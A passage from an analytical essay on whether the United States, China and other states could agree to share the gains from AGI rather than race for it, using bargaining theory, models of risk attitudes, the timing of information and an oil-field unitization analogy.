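This reasoning depends on pooling being safer than racing, which needs a separate argument. If both carried a 20% chance of ruin, each risk-neutral state would again demand 50% of the prize. If pooling carried a 30% chance while racing stayed at 20%, their demands would total 114%, and no division would satisfy both.

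The calculation also counts ruin as no worse than losing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the same simplification in its model of a race, and acknowledges that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Racing becomes more tempting if defeat is less terrible than the model assumes, and less tempting if ruin is worse. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of ruin exceed the benefit of winning safely. In the example above, if ruin is as far below losing as winning is above it, the minimum share drops from 42% to 26%. If ruin is about 2.7 times as far below, the state would join the pool for no share, just to reduce the danger.

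Roussel and colleagues also find that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, because a small cut in safety could then decide who wins. In Forethought's model, insurance is most valuable when the odds are even, so the states that would gain most from a deal may also have the most reason to break it.

The deal itself would use up some of the surplus. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries deciding whether to pause AI development. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4, and expects half of that control whether both race or both pause, so avoiding catastrophe is worth 3 in either case. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40% and each spends 0.8, so racing is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If both pause, the chance is 10% and each spends 0.2, so pausing is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Each country therefore gains 1.5 from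 pausing, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from lower spending.

Each country would secretly resume development if it could get away with it, so they also need monitoring. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable reduces each country's gain by about 0.86, which is more than half, and catches only about a third of secret advances in time. If the reduction were twice as large, neither country would sign. Gan chose these values for illustration rather than estimating them. Still, the lesson also applies to pools, because a small surplus may not outweigh the burden of checking that everyone keeps to the terms.

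### Dividing the surplus

Participation constraints set only the smallest and largest shares a power could receive in a deal. With logarithmic utility and even odds, a power's share could be anything from 1% to 99% of the prize. Such a wide range makes a deal possible, but it leaves negotiators to argue over almost the whole prize.

The usual prediction of how two parties will divide a prize is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. Each party's gain is its utility from the deal minus its utility without one. Two parties in identical positions split the total equally. In Forethought's model, if the United States has a 90% chance of winning, it gets about 88% of the prize and China gets about 12%. Giving each power its minimum and then halving the surplus would divide the prize more evenly, with 70% for the United States and 30% for China.

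Nash's solution favours the leader because it weighs proportional changes in each side's gain. China's utility from racing is only 0.4, and 12% of the prize raises it to nearly 3.1. The United States starts at 3.6 and cannot go above 4. The same increase in utility is therefore a larger proportion of the small American gain than of the large Chinese one. China would lose far more if the talks broke down, which weakens its bargaining position.

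Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that the more risk-averse a bargainer is, the less it gets under Nash's solution. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate and then qualify this theorem in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. Two powers with square-root utility and even odds of winning split the prize equally. If one of them has logarithmic utility instead, its share falls to about 22%, even though its chance of winning has not changed. Its greater risk aversion lowers the minimum it can credibly demand and makes it readier to concede part of the surplus. The states that most need insurance would therefore tend to give up the most to get it.

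Rausser and Simon show that this relationship does not always hold. In Nash's framework, risk aversion affects the bargain only when it concerns gambles that could end in a breakdown of the talks or something comparably bad. A party can therefore be more cautious than another about all other gambles and still be the tougher bargainer.

Caution can also bring better terms. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. A more risk-averse party then needs a better offer to compensate it for that danger. A pool could easily be such an agreement. If a state slowed its own AI programme as part of the deal and the winner then refused to pay, the state would have done better to race. A cautious state might therefore reasonably ask for a larger share.

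A government could also misrepresent its attitude to risk, since outsiders cannot observe it. *Nash equilibria in optimal reinsurance bargaining* models two parties to an insurance contract who choose how risk-averse to appear. Whenever the resulting contract benefits both, they end up appearing equally risk-averse. The pretence does not reduce the total gain, but it strongly affects how much of it each party gets. It is also not obvious whether a government should appear more or less risk-averse than it is. In a model of bargaining as a war of attrition, Osborne found that a party may want to appear more risk-averse.

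States might avoid some of this manoeuvring by settling on an equal split because it is simple. A favourite with a 75% chance of winning would accept an equal split if it had logarithmic utility, but would refuse if it had square-root utility, because it would then need at least 57%.

### States with little chance of winning

Most states have almost no chance of winning the race. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance, China has 35% and five other states have 1% each. With square-root utility and the same prize, the minimum shares are about 36% for the United States, 13% for China and 0.04% for each of the others. Half the prize remains as surplus, so the weak states' minimum demands do not prevent a deal.

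The leaders have a reason to include any state that might win. For example, two leaders might have agreed to share the prize equally, while a single outsider has a 1% chance of beating them both. To remove that risk, the leaders would together be willing to give up about 2% of the prize if they had square-root utility, and about 8% if they had logarithmic utility. The outsider would accept a small fraction of either amount.

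But the leaders may find it easier to prevent an outsider from competing than to give it a share. Under the plan in *AI 2040*, as summarised in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to check that they did. A state that cannot get chips has hardly any chance of winning, so the leaders have no reason to insure themselves against it.

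Adding members also makes the negotiations harder. In the ten-state example with logarithmic utility, admitting the last state nearly doubles what the pool is worth to the other nine. They would rather give that state about half the prize than leave it out, although it values racing on its own at only 2.5 units. Every state would therefore prefer to sign last, and if several wait, the pool may never form. Forethought notes the same problem with collective deals among individuals, where anyone can threaten to hold out for better terms.

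Such problems are a reason to keep the membership small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for halting progress towards superintelligence, would at first put only the United States and China on its governing council. It argues that an agreement with fewer parties is more flexible, and says that other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" might join the council later.

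A state with no chance of winning may still influence who does. The makers of chips and chipmaking equipment have the clearest leverage of this sort. If a supplier's support raised one power's chance from 50% to 60%, then with square-root utility the value of racing would rise for that power from 26% to 36% of the prize. The supplier could ask for much of the difference, either from that power in return for its support or from a rival in return for staying neutral.

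*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the states controlling the chip supply withhold the best chips from countries that set themselves up as unregulated havens for AI development. The same states could presumably demand a share of the prize in return for continued supply.

*Introducing Plan A* describes the chipmaking countries outside the United States and China as "client states kept on very short leashes", which implies that they would take what their patron offered. *GPS-Bench* (2026) classes several of them as swing states, along with the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It had AI models play 13 governments, companies and other parties to the dispute over the 2022 American chip export controls. The simulated parties formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members from both the American and Chinese sides,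 and the swing states joined the Western side. Role-play by language models is weak evidence about real governments. Still, if suppliers are unlikely to change sides, they cannot play the two powers off against each other, and they would need a smaller share.

Suppliers also depend on others. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that Taiwan's leading chip factories need foreign customers as well as equipment, materials and energy, so controlling one bottleneck does not amount to supremacy. This dependence weakens Taiwan's position and gives its own suppliers, including energy exporters, some leverage. The paper also notes that customers cannot quickly approve alternative suppliers, so an interruption does damage immediately. A supplier's leverage is therefore greatest during the race and may fade as the leaders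 build their own factories.

A leader has reasons to want partners even without such pressure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that a joint project could be more legitimate than an American one and could gain a larger lead over competitors by combining several countries' resources. Allies that contribute money, engineers or electricity could expect a share in return.

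A weak state that could never win the prize can also earn a share if it is able to sabotage the leader's project. Suppose one power is certain to win unless a weaker state sabotages its project, and the sabotage would have a 10% chance of leaving the stronger power with 1 unit. The stronger power then faces the same gamble as a favourite with a 90% chance of winning. To remove the threat, it would give up as much as 19% of the prize with square-root utility and 60% with logarithmic utility.

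The threat works only if the leader believes it. Sabotage invites retaliation, so a state would attempt it only if letting the leader win seemed worse, as it might to a state that is likely to lose. In Forethought's model, each power has 10 units today and will have 1 if it loses. With logarithmic utility, any power with less than a 25% chance of winning would rather stop the race and keep what it has than compete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows down. The two sides agree that China may monitor American development, and China might also receive older AI models or direct economic benefits. However, rewarding threats encourages other states to acquire the means of making them.

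A state with no chance of winning, nothing scarce to sell and no means of sabotage would get no share from this kind of bargaining. It would still benefit if the pool made ruin less likely. Any claim it had on the prize would have to rest on Bostrom and colleagues' fairness argument.

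## Whether states are averse to this kind of risk

Insurance has value only to those who dislike risk. Nobody can observe a government's attitude to risk directly, and some governments might prefer the gamble. Suppose two states each value losing the race at 0 and winning it at 1, and the race itself brings no expense or harm. A state with a probability *p* of winning values the race at *p* and its rival values it at 1 − *p*, so the two values always add up to 1. Both states can therefore prefer dividing the prize to racing only if the values they place on their shares add up to more than 1. With square-root utility, for example, half the prize is worth 0.71 to each, for a total of 1.41.

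Only one of the two powers needs to be risk-averse for a deal to be possible. Suppose one power likes gambles and values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. It would demand 71% of the prize in place of an even chance of winning. A rival with square-root utility would settle for 25%, which leaves 4% to spare. Two powers that both liked gambles this much would demand 141% between them, so no deal would be possible. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) describes risk aversion as the common presumption among scholars of international politics, who think that leaders see elimination as very bad compared with gaining more territory. This presumption may not hold in a race for AGI, for several reasons.

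### Rank and relative power

A state might care more about how far ahead it is than about how much it has. Suppose each of two states values an outcome at its own share of the prize minus its rival's. Winning is then worth 1 and losing is worth −1, so for a state with probability *p* of winning, racing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A guaranteed share *s* is worth *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. The state accepts the share only if *s* is at least *p*, and its rival needs at least 1 − *p*. These minimum shares add up to the whole prize whatever the odds, so the surplus is zero.

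Two states that cared only about the gap between them would be indifferent between splitting the prize equally and a race that ended in disaster and left both with nothing, because the gap is zero in both cases. Few governments can care that little about their own losses, so it is more realistic to assume that a state cares about both its own gains and the gap.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed a formula for such a state in 1988. As Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, gives it, the state's utility is

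*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is what the state gets, *W* is what its partner gets, and *k* measures how much it minds the gap. Grieco belongs to the realist school, which holds that states must look after their own survival because no world government will do it for them. On this view, a state will turn down a profitable deal if its partner would gain more and could later convert the difference into military or bargaining power.

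Let *V* and *W* be the square roots of the two states' shares, and let the odds be even. If *k* is 0, each state demands 25% of the prize, which leaves a surplus of 50%. If *k* is 1, each demands about 40% and the surplus is 19%. If *k* is 5, each demands 47% and the surplus is 5%. The surplus shrinks as *k* grows but never reaches zero, because one state's advantage is the other's disadvantage, and the two cancel out when their utilities are added. Concern about relative gains can therefore make a deal between risk-averse states much less valuable and force the shares closer to each state's odds of winning, but in this model it rules out a deal only if a state has no interest in its own gains.

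Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. This matters for a pool because agreements can change constraints more easily than they can change what governments want. If the richer party could not use its extra wealth to attack the other, the poorer one would have less reason to worry about having less.

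Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but finds that it is much less of an obstacle when there are more. Suppose a pool saves two states some of the costs of racing, worth 2 units to one and 3 to the other. If the first state compares itself only with its partner, it falls 1 unit behind and refuses to join. If it compares itself with the average of ten rivals, nine of which gain nothing, that average rises by only 0.3 and the state comes out 1.7 units ahead. However, extra members would not help a pool that offered only insurance to states with linear preferences of this kind, because each would still demand a share equal to its chance of winning, and the demands would still add up to the whole prize.

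Realists did not accept Snidal's finding. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument, and Snidal responded with a further proof that does not depend on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later argued that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute ones, and that new states now come from the breakup of old ones. Under those assumptions, adding states often does not weaken the relative-gains problem. The dispute may matter little for the AGI race, because if only the United States and China can win, the two-state case applies, and there Snidal agrees with the realists.

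### A minimum share for security

Some shares may be too small to be useful. Suppose a state wants only to be safe, and is defenceless if it has less than a certain fraction of the prize. If two rivals each need 30%, any split from 30–70 to 70–30 guarantees that both are safe, which each would prefer to a race it might lose. If each needs 60%, every split leaves at least one of them defenceless, and that state would rather race. Both states would therefore accept a pool only if their thresholds add up to no more than 100%.

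A state could have good reason to insist on more than half. In Fearon's 1996 model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and each division determines their chances of winning a later war. The outcome depends on how sharply those chances change with territory. If they change gently, a state with 30% of the territory might win 40% of the time, and the two states tend to settle into a stable balance. If they change four times as steeply, the same state would win only 10% of the time, and with 25% of the territory or less it would have no chance at all. The larger state can then keep taking small pieces of territory, each too small to be worth a war, until the smaller state has almost disappeared. Under those conditions, a state that was guaranteed 30% of the gains from AGI might soon lose some of that share.

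Fearon also gives a more extreme example, in which a river separates two states at the midpoint of their combined territory. Each state can defend itself well while it holds all of its own bank, but is open to rapid conquest if it loses any of it. If one state becomes better at turning territory into military strength, it may demand more than half, and its rival may prefer war to giving up anything. Both would be better off if the stronger state could commit to taking only a little more, but it would have a strong incentive to exploit its new position. A similar threshold could exist in AI if controlling slightly more than half the world's computing power allowed one side to keep widening its lead.

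The thresholds might also be far below half. Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, and a minuscule economy compared with either. Its nuclear weapons nonetheless make it quite secure against invasion. If a small deterrent still works after AGI, a state might need only a small part of the prize to feel safe, and two rivals could easily both meet their thresholds. A pool that divided income and left existing military forces alone might not come near the thresholds.

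### Leaders who gamble

All these calculations rely on expected utility theory, which may not describe how leaders choose. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed an alternative, prospect theory. In it, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. They tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains, but to take risks when the alternative is a certain loss.

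The same offer of half the prize can therefore attract one leader and repel another. A leader who compares it with the 10 units that each power holds today in Forethought's model sees an enormous gain and does not want to gamble it. A leader who already expects to dominate compares it with the winner's 10,000 units, sees a certain loss of 5,000, and would rather race for the chance of losing nothing.

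Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people value a gain of *x* at *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* at −2.25 × *x*^0.88. The table applies these values to a race with even odds, leaving out prospect theory's adjustments to probabilities.

| Reference point | Smallest acceptable share | Surplus if both powers use this reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Today's position (10 units) | 45% | 9% |
| An equal split (5,000 units) | 38% | 23% |
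| Expected leadership (10,000 units) | 55% | None, as the demands total 109% |

If one power measures gains and losses from today's position and the other from expected leadership, together they demand 99.8%, so a deal is barely possible. A deal is easiest when both already regard an equal split as normal, because racing then threatens each with a loss. Even then, the surplus is well below the 98% that logarithmic utility gives. However, the estimates came from 25 graduate students choosing between modest sums of money, and may be a poor guide to how anyone would value most of the world's future resources.

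Some governments seem to treat leadership as their reference point, so that anything less looks like a loss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the American government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. A president who had promised the public a victory might find it hard to present half the prize as a gain.

No published survey or experiment appears to have put a gamble of this size to national leaders. The closest evidence comes from research on other politicians. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The framing of a choice strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks, and they were more inclined than other people to stick with whatever option was presented as the status quo. This supports the idea that a leader's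 reference point matters, but it does not show which one a president would adopt in a race for AGI.

A leader's personal interests may also differ from the state's. Suppose a leader is sure to stay in office after winning the race, sure to lose office after losing it, and has a 30% chance of surviving the backlash against an equal split. A leader who cares only about staying in office would race whenever the chance of winning was above 30%, even if the country would be much better off with the split. If both leaders were in this position and each had a 50% chance of winning, neither would sign. But if the public welcomed the split, and such a leader had an 80% chance of surviving it, the leader would sign unless the chance of winning was above 80%.

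Fearon (1996) considers it implausible that many states have had leaders who like risk, because the survival of the regime and its territory tends to come first. Yet he lists wars that small states fought against great powers with almost no hope of winning, including Finland's against the Soviet Union in 1939 and Chechnya's against Russia in 1994. He suggests that these states may have been defending a reputation or hoping for outside help, or that their leaders had different incentives from their citizens. Only the last explanation involves leaders gambling at their citizens' expense, so the examples are weak evidence that leaders like risk for its own sake.

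### What follows from assuming a logarithm

The logarithmic utility function that Forethought assumes gives absurd results if the loser keeps nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing makes racing infinitely bad. A power with a 99.9% chance of winning would then accept a guaranteed billionth of the prize instead of racing, which no government would do.

The problem remains even if the loser keeps a little. A favourite with a 90% chance of winning demands 40% of the prize if it would keep 1 unit after losing, 25% if it would keep a hundredth of a unit, and 16% if it would keep a ten-thousandth. Nobody knows which of these amounts best represents defeat in a race for AGI, and outside the model they hardly seem different. The exact size of the surplus in the logarithmic model therefore deserves little trust.

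The case for pooling does not depend on logarithmic utility. With square-root utility, the surplus barely changes if losing leaves a state with nothing instead of 1 unit. A state could also be risk-neutral about everything except its own survival. Suppose it values each additional unit of the prize equally, but considers being conquered half as bad as winning is good. At even odds, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the state would accept a guaranteed quarter of the prize if that were enough to keep it independent. This version of risk aversion is closer to what scholars of international politics usually assume, and it involves no claim about how a government would value its ten-thousandth unit compared with its thousandth.

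Some states might not be risk-averse even in this sense. Forethought notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources roughly in proportion to their amount, since twice the resources could do twice the good. A government determined to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value resources the same way. Two such governments would not mind risk, so they would have nothing to gain from insuring each other.

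### How bad losing would be

A state's demand for insurance also depends on how much it stands to lose. Fearon's 2025 chapter argues that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence, which works because each side can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

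To succeed, a first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the rival could deploy decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities or release them from undersea vehicles near the enemy's ports. If AGI made submarines easy to find in the open ocean, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Fearon accepts that the argument would fail if AGI allowed one side to control the minds of the other's leaders, but thinks this is unlikely.

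If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the race keeps its territory, its government and some bargaining power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the losers might eventually catch up if the winner lacks a decisive strategic advantage. The table shows the surplus as a fraction of the pooled total when the odds are even and the winner still gets 10,000 units, but the loser keeps more.

| Units the loser keeps | Surplus with logarithmic utility | Surplus with square-root utility |
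|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 49% |
| 100 | 80% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 3% |

If the loser keeps 1,000 units instead of 1, a deal also becomes harder to reach at uneven odds. A favourite with logarithmic utility would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning passed 74%, rather than 92%. But the winner would gain slightly less from breaking the deal, because it would owe 4,500 units under an equal split instead of about 5,000. A loser that still had a working deterrent would also be in a much better position to object.

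If nuclear weapons still deter attack after AGI, a small guaranteed share is safe, but states have less need of it. If AGI makes the weapons useless, losing is terrible and states have a strong reason to insure themselves, but a share of less than half may not keep them safe. Conditions for a pool are best between these extremes, for example if a state could defend itself with a fifth of the prize but not with what it would have after losing.

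Fearon's argument is not very reassuring for states without nuclear weapons, because the chapter accepts that AGI could make conventional forces more effective against them. These states may have the most to insure against, but most have little chance of winning the AGI race and so little to offer in return for a guaranteed share.

Leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, which may be wrong, as Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, on preventing attacks on AI projects. A government convinced that losing meant subjugation would value a guaranteed share highly, even if its deterrent were sound. It would also have more reason to attack a rival that seemed about to win. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might instead be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. They would then be comfortable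 coming second, and would want a large guaranteed share before agreeing to pool the risk.

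## Disagreement over the odds and the timing of a deal

A government's estimate of its chances of winning the AGI race can change with every new AI model, while its attitude to risk may stay the same for decades. That estimate determines how large a share it demands, so terms that two states would accept this year may be unacceptable to one of them next year.

### Why the deal has to come before the news

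An agreement to share risk has to be made before the outcome is known. Suppose the hillside and valley households wait for a reliable forecast of whether the year will be wet or dry before they agree to share their harvests. If the forecast is for a wet year, the hillside household knows that it will harvest 100 sacks and has no reason to give any away. Each household is left with its original gamble. Although the forecast is free and available to both, it leaves each household worse off by the equivalent of 6.25 sacks a year, because it prevents the deal.

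This is called the Hirshleifer effect, after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. Public information that arrives before people trade can leave everyone worse off, because it removes the uncertainty they would have insured against. Information can still be worth having if people can act on it. A household that could switch crops after hearing the forecast might gain more than it lost. But the households would do best to sign first and then hear the forecast.

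Evidence about who will win the race for AGI arrives all the time, through test results, chip shipments and intelligence reports. Suppose two powers with even odds learn which of them is ahead, and the leader's chance of winning rises to 90%. In the two-power model with logarithmic utility, the surplus from a deal then falls from 98% of the prize to 60%, whichever power is ahead.

### The shrinking surplus

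Forethought proves that the expected surplus falls over time whatever the starting odds. The proof combines two facts. One is that shared odds are a martingale, a quantity whose best forecast for tomorrow is its value today. If *p*ₜ is the agreed chance of an American victory at time *t*, then

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ

If both powers expected their estimate of America's chance to be higher next month, they would already have raised it. The odds will change, but nobody can predict in which direction.

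The other fact concerns the shape of the surplus. With a prize of 10,000 units, it is

*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

and its second derivative is

*S*″(*p*) = −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*)))

This is negative for every *p*, so the surplus is concave in the odds, and its graph is a dome with its peak at even odds. By Jensen's inequality, the average surplus after the odds have moved is then no higher than the surplus before:

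E[*S*(*p*ₜ₊₁) | *p*ₜ] ≤ *S*(*p*ₜ)

Two powers with uneven odds do better on average by making a deal now than by waiting in case the odds even out. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race, and next year it will have either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus from a deal is 8,409 units now. Next year it will be 9,353 at 70% or 6,016 at 90%, for an average of 7,685. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain because the surplus falls faster as the odds become more uneven.

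The result holds for any concave utility function, not only the logarithm, because a state's certainty equivalent is convex in its chance of winning, which makes the surplus concave in the odds. With square-root utility, the same movement in the odds reduces the average surplus from 3,135 units to 2,939.

The proof assumes that waiting brings no other benefit. If inspectors will have much better tools next year, a later deal with a smaller surplus could be worth more than an early one that nobody can enforce. Forethought concedes that an early deal would have to rely on largely untested monitoring.

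### Why the leader might hold out

Even if the surplus shrinks, one side can gain from delay. In the same example, the least the United States would accept today is 1,585 units. Next year it will be either 631 or 3,981, for an average of 2,306. If each side always gets its minimum plus half the surplus, the United States gets 5,789 units by signing now and an average of 6,148 by waiting. China gets 4,211 now and an average of 3,852 later. China, the weaker power, therefore wants to sign at once, while the United States has a reason to wait.

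Forethought proposes a side payment, here a larger share for the leader. If the United States waits for next year's terms, it will get either 5,308 or 6,989 units, and because it is risk-averse, it values that gamble at about 6,091. China values its own gamble at about 3,759. If China offers the United States 6,100 units today and keeps 3,900, both do better than by waiting.

The room for such a payment is only about 150 units, or 1.5% of the prize, which is what the two powers together would lose to uncertainty over the terms if they waited. Forethought's account suggests more room because it describes the payment as coming out of the surplus that delay would destroy, and in this example the average surplus falls by 724 units. But the powers still divide the full 10,000 units if they sign next year, and most of the fall reflects the leader's higher minimum, which is a gain for the leader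 and not a loss to both. Stubborn negotiators could easily fail to agree on a payment within so small a range.

Two further calculations suggest that holding out is less of a threat to a deal. If there is more than about a 4% chance that the race will end before next year's talks, the leader prefers to sign now, even without a side payment, because it might be left with a single unit. The incentive to wait also depends on the utility function. With square-root utility and the same rule for dividing the surplus, the United States would get 8,000 units from a deal signed today and either 7,000 or 9,000 from one signed next year. A risk-averse leader would rather sign now because the average is the same.

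All this assumes that the leader shares its rival's view of the odds. A government that privately rates its chances above the agreed estimate expects that estimate to rise as the rest of the world comes to share its view, so it does not see the agreed odds as a martingale. Because it expects its terms to improve as the estimate rises, waiting looks profitable.

### When both sides expect to win

The table shows how much of the prize two equally confident powers would demand in total if each relied on its own estimate of the odds. No deal is possible if the total is 100% or more.

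| Each power's estimate of its own chance | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 51% | 100% |
| 60% | 5% | 73% | 120% |
| 70% | 13% | 99% | 140% |
| 80% | 32% | 129% | 160% |
| 90% | 80% | 162% | 180% |
| 95% | 126% | 181% | 190% |

Two powers with logarithmic utility could each believe they had a 90% chance of winning and still accept an even split. At 95% they could not, and no other division would satisfy both. With square-root utility, the limit on such shared confidence is about 70%. If neither power minds risk, any mutual overconfidence rules out a deal. The logarithmic column offers little reassurance, since its results depend on how bad it is for the loser to be left with a single unit.

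High confidence on one side is less of an obstacle to a deal than high confidence on both. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 95% and China puts its own at 60%, and both have logarithmic utility, the shares they demand total 66% of the prize, leaving room for a deal.

Disagreement over the odds can also make a deal easier, if each power fears that it is behind. Two powers with linear utility that each put their own chance of winning at 40% would together demand only 80% of the prize, so they could agree even though neither is averse to risk. A government alarmed by a rival's progress might therefore be easier to reach a deal with than a confident one, provided that it did not respond by racing harder.

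Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have published an estimate of its chances. The American AI Action Plan sets winning as a goal without estimating its likelihood, and Mueller's suggestion about China's leaders is speculation. It is therefore unclear which row of the table best matches the real race, or whether both governments belong in the same row.

### Why talks may not settle the disagreement

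In principle, two governments could correct their overconfidence by sharing what they know. Fearon starts from the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event's probability. On this view, if two rational states disagree about who would win, at least one must know something that the other does not. States may also disagree because of nationalism, or because the question is too complicated for their analysts, but Fearon treats those as failures of rationality.

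In his example, two parties have $100 to divide. If each is certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and $100 is not enough to give both that much. But they cannot both be right about winning. If they pooled what they knew, they would reach a common estimate of the odds and find divisions that both preferred to a fight.

Disagreement over the odds is hard to resolve because each side gains by misleading the other. A state that seems stronger than it is can demand more. A state may also hide its strength if revealing it would help an enemy prepare or attack first. Fearon shows that announcements that require no sacrifice may therefore have no effect. If claiming to be strong won better terms, every state would do it, whatever its true position, so the other side would learn nothing from the claim.

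A state can show its strength or resolve more convincingly by taking steps that a weaker or less determined state might not dare to take, such as building weapons, mobilising troops or signing a treaty that commits it to fight. But these steps can themselves increase the danger of war.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how this can happen. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to far more than 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much years of reform had improved its own army. It offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria throughout 1903, but Russia was confident of its strength and made no real concessions. Japan could not persuade the Russians by announcing that its army was better than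 they thought, because they had no reason to believe it.

AI developers would face a similar difficulty. A laboratory could prove its lead by demonstrating an unreleased model, but this might show rivals which methods work or prompt them to sabotage the project. A government that exaggerated its progress to win a larger share would also risk sabotage, so rivals could not be sure whether to expect it to overstate its progress or hide it.

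Even an honest exchange of information could be dangerous. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model two competitors who each divide their efforts between speed and safety. They compare races in which nobody knows either competitor's capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut corners on safety.

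Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In a 2016 model where the competitor with the slightest advantage always wins, Armstrong and colleagues found that public information could make a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues allow for luck and find that this holds only when a small lead is highly decisive. Otherwise, public information often makes the race safer.

Neither model includes a pool, but both bear on when states should compare their capabilities. If two powers discover that they are close, insurance is worth most to them, but the race may become more reckless if talks fail. If they discover that one is far ahead, the race may become less reckless, but the surplus is smaller. Information clearly helps a deal only where overconfidence has made agreement impossible. For example, two powers with logarithmic utility that each claim a 95% chance of winning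 cannot reach a deal. If they learned that the true odds were 80 to 20, they would have a surplus of 84% to divide. If they had already agreed on even odds, the same discovery would reduce their surplus from 98% to 84%.

### What happened in the oil fields

American oil producers have faced a comparable problem for about a century. Several firms often hold leases over the same underground reservoir, and under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever pumps it out, so each firm drills quickly to drain oil from under its neighbours. A one-acre plot in Kilgore, Texas, had 27 producing wells. Fast pumping also releases the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface, and leaves much of the oil trapped for good.

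Unitization avoids this waste. The leaseholders appoint one firm to run the whole reservoir and divide the net revenue by a formula. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that early unitization would increase oil recovery by two to five times in fields driven by dissolved gas. Despite these potential gains, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) found in *Oil field unitization* that private negotiations generally failed, mainly because firms knew different things about the value of their leases.

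In a companion paper, *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) compared three sets of rules, using data on unitized fields in Wyoming, Oklahoma and Texas from 1948 to 1975. Most of the land in Wyoming was federal, and the federal government encouraged firms to form units before they drilled. Oklahoma and Texas allowed units only on fields that firms had already developed. The table shows how much of each state's oil came from units that covered a whole field.

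| State | When firms could form a unit | Consent required | Share of output in 1948 | Share of output in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Before drilling | Majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63% from 1951, previously 85% | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Unanimous | 0% | 20% |

Some of the gap could reflect the age and size of the fields, so Libecap and Wiggins adjusted for both in a regression. Wyoming's unitized share in 1975 was still 59 percentage points higher than it would have been under Texas's rules, and Oklahoma's was 14 points higher. Three states are too few to isolate the effect of timing, because federal policy also let firms that formed units on federal land keep their leases longer and hold more acreage.

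A comparison within Wyoming addresses part of this objection. The same inducements applied on older federal fields, but firms had developed those fields before forming a unit, and negotiations were long and often failed, as they did in Texas and Oklahoma. Salt Creek, the state's largest field, was discovered in 1917 but not unitized until 1939.

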